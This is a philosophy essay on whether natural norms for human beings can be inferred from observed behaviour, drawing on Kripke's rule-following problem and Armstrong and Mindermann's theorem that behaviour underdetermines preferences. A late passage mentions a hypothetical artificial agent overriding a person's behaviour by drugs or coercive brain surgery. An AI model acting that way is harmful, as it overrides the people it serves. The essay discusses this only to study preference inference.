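Lavin proposes that a feature is normal for a kind if and only if an individual has it because it belongs to that kind. A dog, for example, has four legs because it is a dog. Lavin has a scar in his left eyebrow because he ran into the corner of a table in kindergarten, and his being human doesn't explain it. Even if every human being had such a scar from running into a table, those accidents would still be the explanation.

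Lavin's view handles the cases that the counting rules get wrong. *The Explanatory Link Account of Normality*, where he sets it out, describes a world in which most dogs are amputees but dogs still have four legs in the relevant sense. He also uses albino ravens to argue against the philosopher Bernhard Nickel's rival theory that a trait is normal if the right sort of explanation accounts for its presence in the population. Genes explain albinism as well as they explain harmless variation in colour, and Nickel leaves it to biologists to decide which explanations count. Lavin suspects that biologists separate the two cases by asking what is adaptive for ravens, which already involves an idea of how ravens ought to be. Counting wouldn't separate them, since albinism could in principle spread to most ravens.

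Lavin may face a similar problem. Being human helps explain why people have two lungs, but also why they get bad backs and choke on their food. Someone has to decide which of the things it explains are part of a sound human life. Lavin's own example of a natural but not universal human trait is being a friend, and he supports it by saying that the fullest and best human lives include friends, which may well be true but can't be established from frequencies.

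Lavin's account at least makes clear what the two observers of the village disagree about. Foot's sympathiser thinks the 199 share because they are human, while the admirer of Callicles thinks they share because of how the village raised them. Lavin also allows that several contrary features can all be normal for one kind, as different hair colours are for humans. Perhaps sharing and keeping are like that, and nobody in the village is defective, which neither observer has considered. Lavin says explicitly that he is analysing what people mean when they call something normal, not offering a way to find out what is normal.

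### Asking people what is normal

The observers could try asking the villagers what is normal. People use the word "normal" every day, and most have long experience of other people.

Bear and Knobe, in *Normality* (2017), investigated what people do with the word. They assigned 92 people at random to three groups and asked about 20 quantities, such as the number of hours of television a person watches in a day. One group estimated the average, another gave the ideal and another said what was normal. These are some of the mean answers:

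| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television watched per day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Lies told per week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on an exam | 34.64 | 3.50 | 15.97 |
| Money cheated on taxes | 604.56 | 136.45 | 636.60 |

For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal. Cheating on taxes was one of the six exceptions. Three of the six were exceptions again when the researchers repeated the study with more people, so "normal" is probably not a simple blend of average and ideal.

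Beliefs about what is good seem to affect the answers, not just correlate with them. In a later experiment, Bear and Knobe showed 302 people pictures of 100 "stagnars", an invented hunting tool, with a grade for how well each one worked. They varied which lengths were common and, separately, which length earned an A. When people used a slider to show a normal stagnar, both the common lengths and the best length influenced their answers. People asked to show an average stagnar did not shift their answers towards the best length, so the grades had not simply distorted their memory of what they saw.

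A survey of what people consider normal is therefore not neutral data about what is characteristic of human beings. If the villagers say that keeping a windfall isn't normal, their answer may combine an estimate of how often people keep things with disapproval of those who do, and it doesn't show how much each contributes. The observers can record the answer as a remark, but they can't treat it as a measurement of the human life form without adopting the villagers' values. Asking separately about the average and the ideal, as Bear and Knobe did, would distinguish the two, but the ideal would still only be what the villagers think is good.

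These results are a problem for both sides. As Foot would expect, "normal" doesn't seem to be a purely statistical term. But what people call normal depends partly on what they think is average, whereas a natural norm is supposed to hold whatever the average is.

Asking the villagers whether human beings share windfalls, without using the word "normal", would not solve the problem. Knobe (2024), in *In What Sense are Generics Normative?*, imagines someone telling a teacher who has just humiliated a pupil that "a teacher tries to help her students". The speaker is holding the teacher to an ideal, not just reporting what teachers tend to do. Villagers who agree that human beings share might likewise be holding the woman with the fish to an ideal.

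### What the counts are good for

Lockhart and Lott insist that people can make natural-historical judgments correctly only in the light of observation. This can be true even if the judgments aren't about frequencies. In the same way, a high thermometer reading is evidence that a child is ill, although "she is ill" doesn't mean that the thermometer reads 39 degrees.

A minority of the 50 adult jellies can be excellent evidence of what is characteristic. Suppose that 20 have exactly 144 tentacles, none has more, and the other 30 have various smaller numbers, often with stumps where the rest should be. If the life form had 140 tentacles, the diver would have to explain why 20 animals had each grown four extra ones in the same four places. If it has 144 and fish bite some off, that explains both the 20 complete animals and the 30 with fewer. The diver can check that fish remove tentacles and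 never add them before he decides how many the animal ought to have.

The villagers' figure of 199 out of 200 is much higher than 20 out of 50, but it is much weaker evidence of what is characteristic of human beings. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first. We would expect nearly everyone in the village to share if sharing is characteristic of human beings and the woman is defective, but also if human beings characteristically keep what they catch and the village has trained them out of it.

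A larger record might improve on this. If people everywhere turned out to share windfalls, however they were raised, the admirer would have to suppose that every society had hit on the same training, which looks like too much of a coincidence. But Callicles offers an explanation in Plato's *Gorgias*, where he claims that the weak, who are the majority, make the laws to hold back the strong. If he is right, then wherever people live together, the weak have a reason to teach their children to share.

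## Separating what people aim at from their mistakes

Callicles thinks the villagers share their fish because they have learned not to act on their wish to keep them. Foot's sympathiser thinks they share because they want to. The woman may be after money, or she may have misjudged how to keep her neighbours' goodwill. To choose between such explanations, the observers have to separate what people are aiming at from the ways they fall short of it.

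### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised a problem of this kind about arithmetic in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), someone who has never added a number above 56 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If the sceptic is right and she means to go on as before, she should answer 5. Kripke grants that the suggestion is wild, but every sum she has ever done fits both functions. Since nobody does more than finitely many sums, some such rival to addition will always fit the sums a person has done.

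The natural reply is that she would have said 125 if anyone had asked her last year. This appeals to her dispositions, meaning what she would do in situations that may never arise. A list of those would contain far more than any record of what she did. Kripke thought even that list was not enough, because some numbers take more than a lifetime to read out, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers.

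His other objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose she regularly forgets to carry, and would answer 115 when asked to add 68 and 57. We would like to say that she means plus and gets it wrong, but her dispositions fit equally well with her correctly computing some other function, whose value for those numbers is 115. She can't make a mistake if whatever she is disposed to answer counts as right, so we would have to specify which of her dispositions count.

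In *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, Jackman replies that we can recognise a mistake because it conflicts with the rest of what the person does. Someone who calls a distant raccoon a "cat" in bad light will call it a raccoon from closer up, and also believes that cats don't turn into raccoons when one approaches. Similarly, the woman who answers 115 might count out 125 pebbles when she puts the two piles together. This seems right about most errors of addition, but Jackman needs a principle, which he calls Charity, that a speaker's words have the meanings that best fit everything the speaker accepts, for example by making as much of it as possible true. An observer who uses such a principle assumes that speakers mostly get things right, which is fairly safe for sums but much less safe for whether people do what they really want.

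### The theorem

Computer scientists call the attempt to infer what someone wants from what they do *inverse reinforcement learning*. Their usual methods assume that people choose the best action available, or at least choose better actions more often than worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the person is. They use four definitions:

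- A *policy*, π, is a complete rule that assigns an action to every situation.
- A *reward function*, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, which states how good that action is by the person's own preferences.
- A *planner*, *p*, turns reward functions into policies. It contains all of the person's rationality, biases and lapses, and determines what the person would have done with any other preferences.
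- A pair (*p*, *R*) is *compatible* with π if *p*(*R*) = π, so that someone with those preferences and that planner would behave exactly as this person does.

Armstrong and Mindermann then assume that the observer has perfect knowledge of the policy and of how the world responds to each action. This observer can predict everything the person will do, so a short record can't explain the gap they go on to find, just as it couldn't with the two coins.

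**Theorem 1.** For every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

*Proof.* Let *p* be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then *p*(*R*) = π.

The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π does so for at least one reward function. The policy therefore puts no restriction on the reward function and hardly any on the planner.

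The proof can look like a cheat, because a planner that ignores its input isn't planning anything. But plenty of planners that do respond to preferences cause the same trouble. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs, which can be built for any policy, and only one of them uses a planner that ignores preferences:

- The person wants nothing. The reward is 0 everywhere, and the planner produces π regardless.
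- The person wants exactly what he does. The reward is 1 for whichever action π selects and 0 for any other, and a *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants the opposite of all he does. The rewards are the negatives of those in the previous pair, and an *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

### Cake and salad

Suppose a man always eats cake when he is tired and salad when he is rested. These two rules are his whole policy. Assume for now that what he eats does not affect how tired he is the next day. The table gives the three degenerate pairs and two more ordinary explanations for his policy.

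| Reading | Rewards when tired | Rewards when rested | Planner | What he eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants exactly what he does | cake 1, salad 0 | cake 0, salad 1 | Takes the highest | Tired: cake (1 beats 0). Rested: salad (1 beats 0) |
| Wants nothing | cake 0, salad 0 | cake 0, salad 0 | Ignores rewards | Tired: cake. Rested: salad |
| Wants the opposite of all he does | cake −1, salad 0 | cake 0, salad −1 | Takes the lowest | Tired: cake (−1 is below 0). Rested: salad (−1 is below 0) |
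| Wants salad, lapses when tired | cake 0, salad 1 | cake 0, salad 1 | Takes the highest when rested, the lowest when tired | Tired: cake (0 is below 1). Rested: salad (1 beats 0) |
| Wants cake, is inhibited when rested | cake 1, salad 0 | cake 1, salad 0 | Takes the highest when tired, the lowest when rested | Tired: cake (1 beats 0). Rested: salad (0 is below 1) |

All five produce the same behaviour. Most people would probably choose "wants salad, lapses when tired" without much thought, because they know what tiredness does to self-control. But the man might love cake and worry about his figure when he has the energy. Callicles explains the villagers' behaviour in this second way.

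Asking the man whether he wants cake or salad wouldn't settle the question, because a complete policy already includes his answer. If he says he wants salad, someone who thinks he wants cake can extend the planner so that the inhibition also controls what he admits. People do make excuses like this about food, so the extension isn't far-fetched.

Another rule would require that a person gets what he wants most of the time. Suppose the man eats cake on the four evenings a week when he is tired and salad on the three when he is rested. He succeeds on four evenings out of seven if he wants cake and on three if he wants salad, so this rule favours cake. If he were tired on only three evenings, it would favour salad. It seems unlikely that one more rested evening a week should reverse what we think he wants.

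### What it costs to act on the wrong pair

In physics, it often doesn't matter which of two theories is true if they make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the theorem's two authors, gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle just as general relativity requires. An engineer could use either theory to build the same satellite. But when two accounts of a person's preferences predict the same behaviour, the choice between them matters as soon as anyone acts on it. A commenter on the post points out that someone who drinks coffee every morning might want help to stop. By similar reasoning, one could conclude that people want heroin and are making a mistake by not trying it.

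Suppose a helper takes over the cooking for the man with the cake during a week with four tired evenings and three rested ones. The helper decides which pair is correct and serves whatever that pair's reward function ranks highest. Computer scientists measure the damage by *regret*, which is the best total reward the man could have had minus the total he gets. The table gives the regret for the week.

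| Helper serves | He wants what he does | He wants the opposite | He wants salad | He wants cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake when tired, salad when rested | 0 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Salad when tired, cake when rested | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Salad every evening | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Cake every evening | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0 |

If the man wants nothing, the regret is 0 whatever the helper serves. If he wants cake and the helper is sure that he wants salad, the regret is 7, the worst possible. It would have been only 3 if the helper had left him to feed himself.

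A cautious helper might look for a menu that does tolerably well on every reading, but no menu can guarantee an expected regret below 3.5. If the man wants salad, each cake adds 1 to the regret, and if he wants cake, each salad does. The two totals always sum to 7, so at least one is 3.5 or more. Tossing a coin every evening achieves this limit, with an expected regret of 3.5 on both readings.

The same limit holds generally. Armstrong and Mindermann take the result from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues about agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. For any policy π that a helper might follow,

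max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and *R* of Reg(π′, *R*)

The reasoning about the menu extends to a proof that a helper who can rule out no reward function risks at least half of the largest regret possible under any reward function, whatever policy he adopts. For any *R*, his regret under *R* and his regret under −*R* sum to the gap between the best and worst totals possible under *R*. This gap is the largest regret that any policy could have under *R*. For the *R* with the widest gap, at least one of the helper's two regrets must be half of that gap or more.

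### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Nobody needs an experiment to reject the angels, because the theory without them is simpler. Perhaps the observer should likewise choose the simplest compatible pair. Kripke's sceptic rejects this sort of answer in the case of quus. Armstrong and Mindermann reject it for preferences, using a standard measure of simplicity called *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of a thing. The argument has three steps:

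1. Every compatible pair contains the policy, since anyone who has the planner and the reward function can feed one to the other and get π. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn a program for π into any of the degenerate pairs. To get the rewards of the man who wants exactly what he does, for example, the program runs π and returns 1 if the action matches and 0 if it doesn't. A greedy planner is a short loop that looks for the highest number.
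3. So the degenerate pairs are within a small distance of the simplest pair there is.

This is their Proposition 7. Proposition 8 concerns whichever pair of planner and reward function we would think sensible. If we reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner treat each reward function as its negative, the two reversals cancel and the behaviour stays the same. The new pair's program is longer by little more than two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to choose between the pairs. In the cake example, reversing "wants salad, lapses when tired" produces "wants cake, is inhibited when rested", apart from a constant that doesn't affect his preferences.

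The proofs of both propositions assume a "reasonable" programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if converting one pair into another in these ways never adds more than some small amount *c* to the length of the shortest program. They admit that one could design a language in which the sensible pair has the one-character program "0", but the designer would already have to know which pair is sensible.

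How small *c* has to be is a matter of judgement. On the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's starting probability, so two pairs that differ by ten bits differ in starting probability by a factor of about a thousand. In a report published by NeurIPS, a referee of an earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) complained that the corresponding constant could be large and asked for an upper bound. The final version still doesn't give a figure for *c*. This is a fair criticism of Proposition 7, but it matters less for Proposition 8, because a minus sign adds little to a program's length in any language that people actually use.

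Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They call this Conjecture 9 and argue for it without proving it. A sensible pair would have to specify the exact size of each human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy doesn't determine which of these effects are errors, and people's judgements about that vary. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants in another study changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe and have not found one.

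The cake example doesn't support the conjecture, since the sensible reading is about as short as the others. The case for the conjecture depends on how messy real people are, and it's quite a good case. The referee who had asked for an upper bound initially called the assumption strong and unjustified, but then found the reply convincing.

Simplicity is not enough to identify the sensible pair, whether or not the conjecture is true. If it is true, a preference for simplicity counts against the sensible pair. If it is false, the sensible pair may be among the simplest, but so are the degenerate pairs and the sensible pair's reversal. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about what others want must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation.

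### When the observer knows how rational the agent is

Economists had found a different gap much earlier, which is easy to confuse with this one. They study agents who choose better actions more often, according to a fixed formula. For each action in each situation, let *Q* be its immediate reward plus the value of what it is likely to lead to. In the standard model, the agent takes an action with a probability proportional to e^*Q*. The observer does not know the reward function but knows everything else: this formula, the agent's full policy, how actions change the situation and how much the agent discounts the future.

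Even then, the observer can't recover it completely. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the result to several papers from 1993 to 2002, one of them by Rust. Choose any function Φ that gives each situation a number, and let β be the discount factor. Then replace the reward *r* with

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − β · E[Φ(*s*′)]

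where *s*′ is the situation that follows and E is the expected value. The agent behaves exactly as before.

A variant of the cake example shows why. Suppose salad leaves the man rested the next day and cake leaves him tired. He values tomorrow at 90% of today, and his rewards are 1 for salad and 0.5 for cake. If we subtract 0.9 from the reward for every salad and add 1 to the reward for every meal he eats rested, salad is worth only 0.1 tonight, but it brings him an extra 1 tomorrow, which is worth 0.9 today. Its total value is still 1. His behaviour therefore can't show whether he likes salad or puts up with it to feel rested.

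Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that this is essentially the only ambiguity for agents of the known type. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved the equivalent result for machine learning and also show the size of the ambiguity by counting. With *n* situations and *k* actions, a reward function has *n* × *k* numbers. The policy supplies only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation sum to 1, so *n* numbers remain unknown, one for each situation. For two situations and two meals, the rewards contain four numbers and the policy supplies two.

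This ambiguity is far less serious than the one in Theorem 1. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that the observer can still work out how much better one policy is than another, as long as the environment stays the same. For example, a helper cooking for this man could choose the right menu without knowing why he eats salad.

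The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose a pill keeps the man rested whatever he eats. If he likes salad, he will go on eating it, but if he ate it only to stay rested, he will mostly switch to cake. Economists often resolve the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in each situation. Kang calls this a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong assumed reward can fit all past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict behaviour after a change. Both descriptions are accurate, but the warning matters more for finding out what the man likes.

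New environments can also help identify an agent's rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same agent in two sufficiently different environments identifies its rewards up to a constant. In the pill example, the observer would wait to see what the man eats. This works because the observer already knows how the man's preferences lead to his choices. Without that knowledge, a switch to cake might mean that he only ever wanted to feel rested, or that he still wants salad and the pill has weakened his self-control. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that watching an agent in more environments need not remove the ambiguity they found, since a planner can make different mistakes in each one.

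### Predicting what an agent will do somewhere new

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that knowing what an agent wants, and that it is competent, is not enough to predict its behaviour in every environment. They assume that an AI system maximises its expected utility, that the observer can see this utility in the data, and that the system is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it. But the observer doesn't know how the system thinks those effects come about.

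Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. Its developers consider using it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models, either of which the AI might be using. Both fit everything anyone has observed, but they favour different treatments for the new patients.

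The observations still help a little. With utility between 0 and 1, the AI's preference for one treatment over the other could lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Its past behaviour narrows this to between −0.4 and 0.8. Since that range includes both negative and positive values, the observer can't rule out either treatment. In other cases the range is narrow enough to exclude an action, and observations from more environments can narrow it further. But if the AI knows that part of its environment has changed and the observer has no idea how, past behaviour excludes nothing.

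This limit concerns what the agent believes about the world, whereas the cake example concerns what the agent wants. Both problems arise when Bellot and colleagues drop the assumption that the observer can see the AI's real utility. If the observer knows nothing about how the real utility relates to the observed one, the range returns to its full width.

### Looking inside

These results all concern an observer who sees only what an agent does. An observer who could also see how the agent reaches its decisions might do better, and Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker in which this seems to be true.

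Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds both of the remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can either fold or call and compare hands, and she calls.

Alice may want the money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob's love, have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose, and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. The reward functions for money and for love are exact opposites in this hand, but under both interpretations Alice acts rationally given what she believes about Bob's cards.

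Suppose that Alice is a computer program and we can read the code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. Another estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. Both versions call in this hand, but the first seems to aim at winning money and the second at losing to Bob.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the labels in the code are accurate. The second program contains a number labelled as the probability of winning. If that number is really the probability that *Bob* will win, the program calls when it estimates that Bob will probably lose, so its goal is to win money after all, and it has mistaken his confidence for a bluff. The code is the same on both readings, and the states of a human brain don't come with labels.

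## Whether the result about preferences also holds for natural norms

The theorem about planners and rewards concerns what one person wants. The observers of the fishing village are arguing about what is sound in a human being, which is a different question, because the woman could want only money, get it, and still be defective. Armstrong and Mindermann do not discuss natural norms, so using their result against Aristotelian naturalism is arguing by analogy.

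The result may seem to extend to natural norms because its proof makes few assumptions. Someone looking for natural norms knows what people do and tries to split that into a standard and individuals' failures to meet it, much as the observer in the theorem tries to split a policy.

| Problem about preferences | Problem about natural norms |
|---|---|
| Policy: what one person does in every situation | Complete behavioural record: what every person does in every situation |
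| Reward function: how good each action is by that person's preferences | Natural norm: which ways of acting are sound in a human being |
| Planner: how the person gets from preferences to actions, mistakes included | Account of failure: who lives up to the norm, what the others do instead, and why |
| Compatible pair: a planner and a reward function that together give the policy | Compatible pair: a norm and an account of failure that together give the record |

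A planner has to determine what the person would have done with any other preferences, whereas nobody expects an account of failure to cover what the villagers would have done if they had been another species. But the proof doesn't depend on that part of the planner, because it needs only a planner that turns one chosen reward function into the observed policy.

### A village of a hundred

Another imaginary village has 100 adults. In ordinary years, 70 of them share a windfall, 25 keep it and leave other people's alone, and 5 take from others. A norm for windfalls has to specify whether each of these three ways of acting is sound, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible norms.

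| What is sound in a human being | Defective villagers | A possible account of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing, keeping or taking | 0 | Nobody fails |
| Sharing or keeping | 5 | Five people never learned to leave others' things alone |
| Sharing or taking | 25 | Twenty-five are too timid to have dealings with their neighbours |
| Sharing | 30 | Hardship has made 30 people grasping |
| Keeping or taking | 70 | Reproaches in childhood have made 70 people afraid to hold on to anything |
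| Keeping | 75 | Seventy give out of fear and five steal out of envy |
| Taking | 95 | Ninety-five lack the nerve |
| None of these | 100 | Property has corrupted everyone, and a sound human being would leave the windfall where it lay |

Every row yields the same 70 sharers, 25 keepers and 5 takers. Some of the accounts of failure are silly, but an observer who has only the tally can't show that, even with another ten years of the same data.

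The degenerate pairs from the cake example have counterparts here. The man who wants exactly what he does corresponds to the top row, where the norm is whatever people do. Many people hold something like this view when they say it takes all sorts. The man who wants the opposite of all he does corresponds to the bottom row, where the norm is the opposite of whatever people do. The Calvinist doctrine of total depravity, on which sin has corrupted every part of human nature, comes close to this view.

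The table has no row for the man who wants nothing, because his counterpart is the view that there is no norm. That view differs from the top row, where all 100 villagers meet a standard. Tim Lewens sketches a version of the no-norm view in *Species Natures* (2020): we have to think of organisms as having life forms, but life forms are not real. In his example, an embryologist can't study every way a fertilised egg might turn out, so she picks certain end-points and treats them as proper development. Lockhart and Lott reply that, by Thompson's transcendental argument, she was already relying on a life form when she recognised sperm and eggs, so she can't be adding life forms to a living world that she first observed without them. Their argument is about concepts and doesn't draw on records of embryos. It also leaves open whether the human life form includes any norm about windfalls.

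Although nobody seriously believes that the man with the cake wants the opposite of everything he does, serious people have held all three of the corresponding views about human nature. A defender of natural norms therefore can't dismiss those views merely by calling them degenerate.

### Flying chimpanzees

Many answers fit the evidence but are not worth considering. Lockhart and Lott imagine an ignoramus who has never seen a chimpanzee and claims that chimpanzees fly by flapping their arms. When a primatologist objects that none of them do, he answers that the ones we see are all defective, and reminds her that natural-historical judgments aren't statistical. Lockhart and Lott grant that he can say this but deny that it makes his claim as reasonable as the primatologist's. She can show him why by pointing to what she and others have observed.

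This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that underdetermination makes all judgments about life forms equally good. But it does not yet answer the theorem, because Armstrong and Mindermann agree that some pairs are reasonable and others absurd. They think people need assumptions to tell them apart, so it matters what the primatologist assumes and whether those assumptions are normative.

She doesn't seem to need much. On Lockhart and Lott's view, the ignoramus can be right only if flying chimpanzees exist or once existed, but no chimpanzee has ever flown, and none has the anatomy to fly. In this case, observation does eliminate a candidate norm, because she can conclude that flying isn't part of how chimpanzees live without assuming anything about how they ought to live.

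In the village, the same reasoning eliminates at most the bottom row. If no human being has ever left a windfall where it lay, then doing so is not part of how human beings live. But human beings do share, keep and take, so the other seven rows remain. The villagers' conduct is more like a case that Lewens raises, in which some chimpanzees kill newborns, as some do in fact, and two naturalists disagree about whether this is characteristic of chimpanzees or a malfunction. Lewens suspects that one could maintain "many different systems of incompatible judgements" about such a case. Lockhart and Lott call it a hard case that needs more observation.

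### Differences between norms and preferences

One difference is that a norm need not be anyone's goal. An armadillo with three legs isn't trying to have four. This difference doesn't rule out any row of the table, because the proof never assumes that the person is trying to obtain the reward. The man who wants the opposite of everything he does, for example, isn't trying to obtain it. The ambiguity arises because two unknown things combine to produce one known thing, which is as true of norms as of goals.

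A natural norm also belongs to a kind, whereas a reward function belongs to one person. The definition of a natural norm therefore rules out, without any further assumption, a view on which each villager has a private standard that is met by whatever that villager does. But that view can be restated as the top row, which is a single norm for everyone. Lockhart and Lott allow natural-historical judgments of the form "S's grow in one of two ways", so a defender of natural norms can't reject the top row just because it contains an "or".

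A more important difference is that natural-historical judgments form systems. Thompson holds that each judgment in a natural history explains others and that others explain it in turn. For instance, the umbrella jelly's bell contracts in a certain way because that is how the jelly moves through the water. A reward function, by contrast, can assign any number to any action, and the numbers don't have to make sense together.

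This requirement can eliminate candidates. Lockhart and Lott consider the claim that the human being lives to the age of four. They say it would be false even if some disaster made it statistically accurate, because human beings are not fully developed at four. The claim is inconsistent with the rest of what we know about human growth. We can't use the same knowledge to choose between 60 and 110, and Lockhart and Lott suggest that neither is right, since there may be no specific age to which the human being lives.

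The need for a system also blocks the most sweeping version of the analogy. Suppose someone reverses the whole human life form, as one can reverse a reward function and its planner together. On this account, the human heart characteristically doesn't pump blood, the lungs don't take in air, the stomach doesn't digest, and every living person is defective in all these respects. A natural history is supposed to describe how human beings live, and nothing of that description would be left. The concept of a life form therefore rules out the wholesale reversal, without relying on a view about how people should behave.

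The admirer of Callicles can disagree with Foot without reversing every judgment. He can accept the judgments about the heart, the lungs and most of human social life, and change only those about sharing and closely related judgments. Foot's sympathiser might say that sharing fits into human life as a whole, because children need feeding for many years, catches are irregular, and people remember who helped them. The admirer might say that people differ greatly in strength and skill, that the able provide for their own children and followers out of what they win, and that everyone else uses reproaches to get a portion. Both can explain the long childhoods, the bad catches and the reproaches. One of these systems may fit together better than the other, but we need a standard for what counts as fitting better. If the standard is that more people thrive, the admirer will reply that he rejects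 it.

Finally, the theorem concerns one agent, but the village has a hundred people, and differences among them can rule out a particular account of failure. Suppose that 20 of the 25 keepers are short of food, while the sharers have plenty. An observer who believes that human beings share, and who had attributed the keeping to laziness, now has reason to attribute it to hunger instead. Ruling out a norm is harder, because the observer would have to exclude every account of failure that could go with it. If all the keepers had been well fed, the observer could still have believed that human beings share and blamed a bad upbringing instead of hunger.

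### Feeding the keepers

The observers could also change the conditions. Suppose they feed the 20 hungry keepers for a few months, and all 20 start to share. The village now has 90 sharers, 5 keepers and 5 takers.

The experiment has ruled out the idea that these 20 people keep windfalls whatever their circumstances. Foot's sympathiser will say it also shows that human beings share, and that hunger was preventing these people from doing so. But this follows only if being well fed reveals the norm rather than distorts it. The admirer can say that human beings keep what they gain, and that a full stomach makes them careless with their goods. Someone else might say that human beings share when they are well fed and keep when they are hungry, in which case none of the 20 was defective at either time. Lockhart and Lott explicitly allow norms that depend on circumstances.

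Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar problem in an appendix. They imagine an artificial agent that can override a person's behaviour, in an extreme case by drugs or coercive brain surgery. The person's complete policy includes what he does after that happens. It fits the reading that he now wants something different and is pursuing it rationally, but it also fits the reading that he wants what he always wanted and the agent is forcing him to act against it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that their framework has no natural default, so it doesn't show which of the two conditions is the interference. People can tell that feeding someone is not like operating on his brain because they know what is good for human beings.

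Something like the feeding experiment has happened without an experimenter. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull did fieldwork from 1964 to 1967 among the Ik, a small ethnic group in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda, and a severe famine struck while he was there. He described people so selfish that they abandoned their children, and he took this as evidence about human beings in general. Human Journey's *The Mountain People* quotes his verdict that the qualities we value are "superficial luxuries we can afford in time of plenty". Time's *Misuse of Arcadia* quotes him as saying that human values are "not inherent in humanity at all".

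Half a century later, Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020), in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, reported that Ik households shared food every day. The researchers also asked 120 adults to divide 2,000 shillings, about a day's wage, between themselves and an anonymous member of their community. In the plain version of the game, 30 players gave away 23% on average. The average in 17 comparable studies of other societies was 35%, but the results varied so much that a new study's average could be expected to fall anywhere between 19% and 52%. Players gave significantly more when the recipient was in need and the researchers had first asked the players about spirits said to punish people who don't share. Even so, the most common choice across all versions was to give nothing.

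Townsend and colleagues accept that Turnbull may have described what he saw accurately, but they conclude that the selfishness was a by-product of famine. They point out that people ate human flesh during the Irish famine of the 1840s without anyone calling Irish culture cannibalistic. They are disputing the claim that the Ik have a selfish culture, which is narrower than a claim about human nature. But their disagreement with Turnbull has the same form as the one about the keepers, because he thought hunger had revealed what people are like underneath, while they think it did damage.

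Their argument is probably the stronger one. Starvation had exhausted the Ik, and exhausted people can't do much for one another. Nobody disputes that starvation is bad for the human body, which is some reason to suspect that it also spoils human conduct. This reasoning uses accepted norms about the body to support a disputed one about conduct. It also assumes that people's wills work best under the same conditions as their bodies, which the games can't establish.

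Callicles could even accept this, since he blames training rather than food for spoiling people. The Ik have such training too, in an adage that it is good to share and a belief in spirits that enforce it. Testing his view would require changing how people grow up and then deciding which upbringing did the damage.

Experiments can fill in a partial record of behaviour, but they can't add to the complete policy in the theorem, which already includes what a person would do if someone fed him, starved him or raised him differently.

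### Four gaps

Arguments about behaviour and norms often fail to distinguish four gaps between evidence and conclusion. More data help with only some of them.

| Gap | In the village | Do more data narrow it? |
|---|---|---|
| From observed to unobserved cases | From the windfalls on record to the next one | Yes |
| From frequency to natural-historical judgment | From "70 in 100 share" to "human beings share" | More counting doesn't, but evidence about causes can |
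| From complete behaviour to the standard behind it | From all that the villagers would ever do to which of them are defective | No, because the record is already complete |
| From what is characteristic to what anyone ought to do | From "human beings share" to "she ought to share" | No |

How to infer unobserved cases from observed ones is the ordinary problem of induction, and it is no worse for natural norms than for other subjects. Kripke begins his example of plus and quus with this problem, then turns to the gap between people's behaviour and the standard that applies to it when he considers their regular mistakes.

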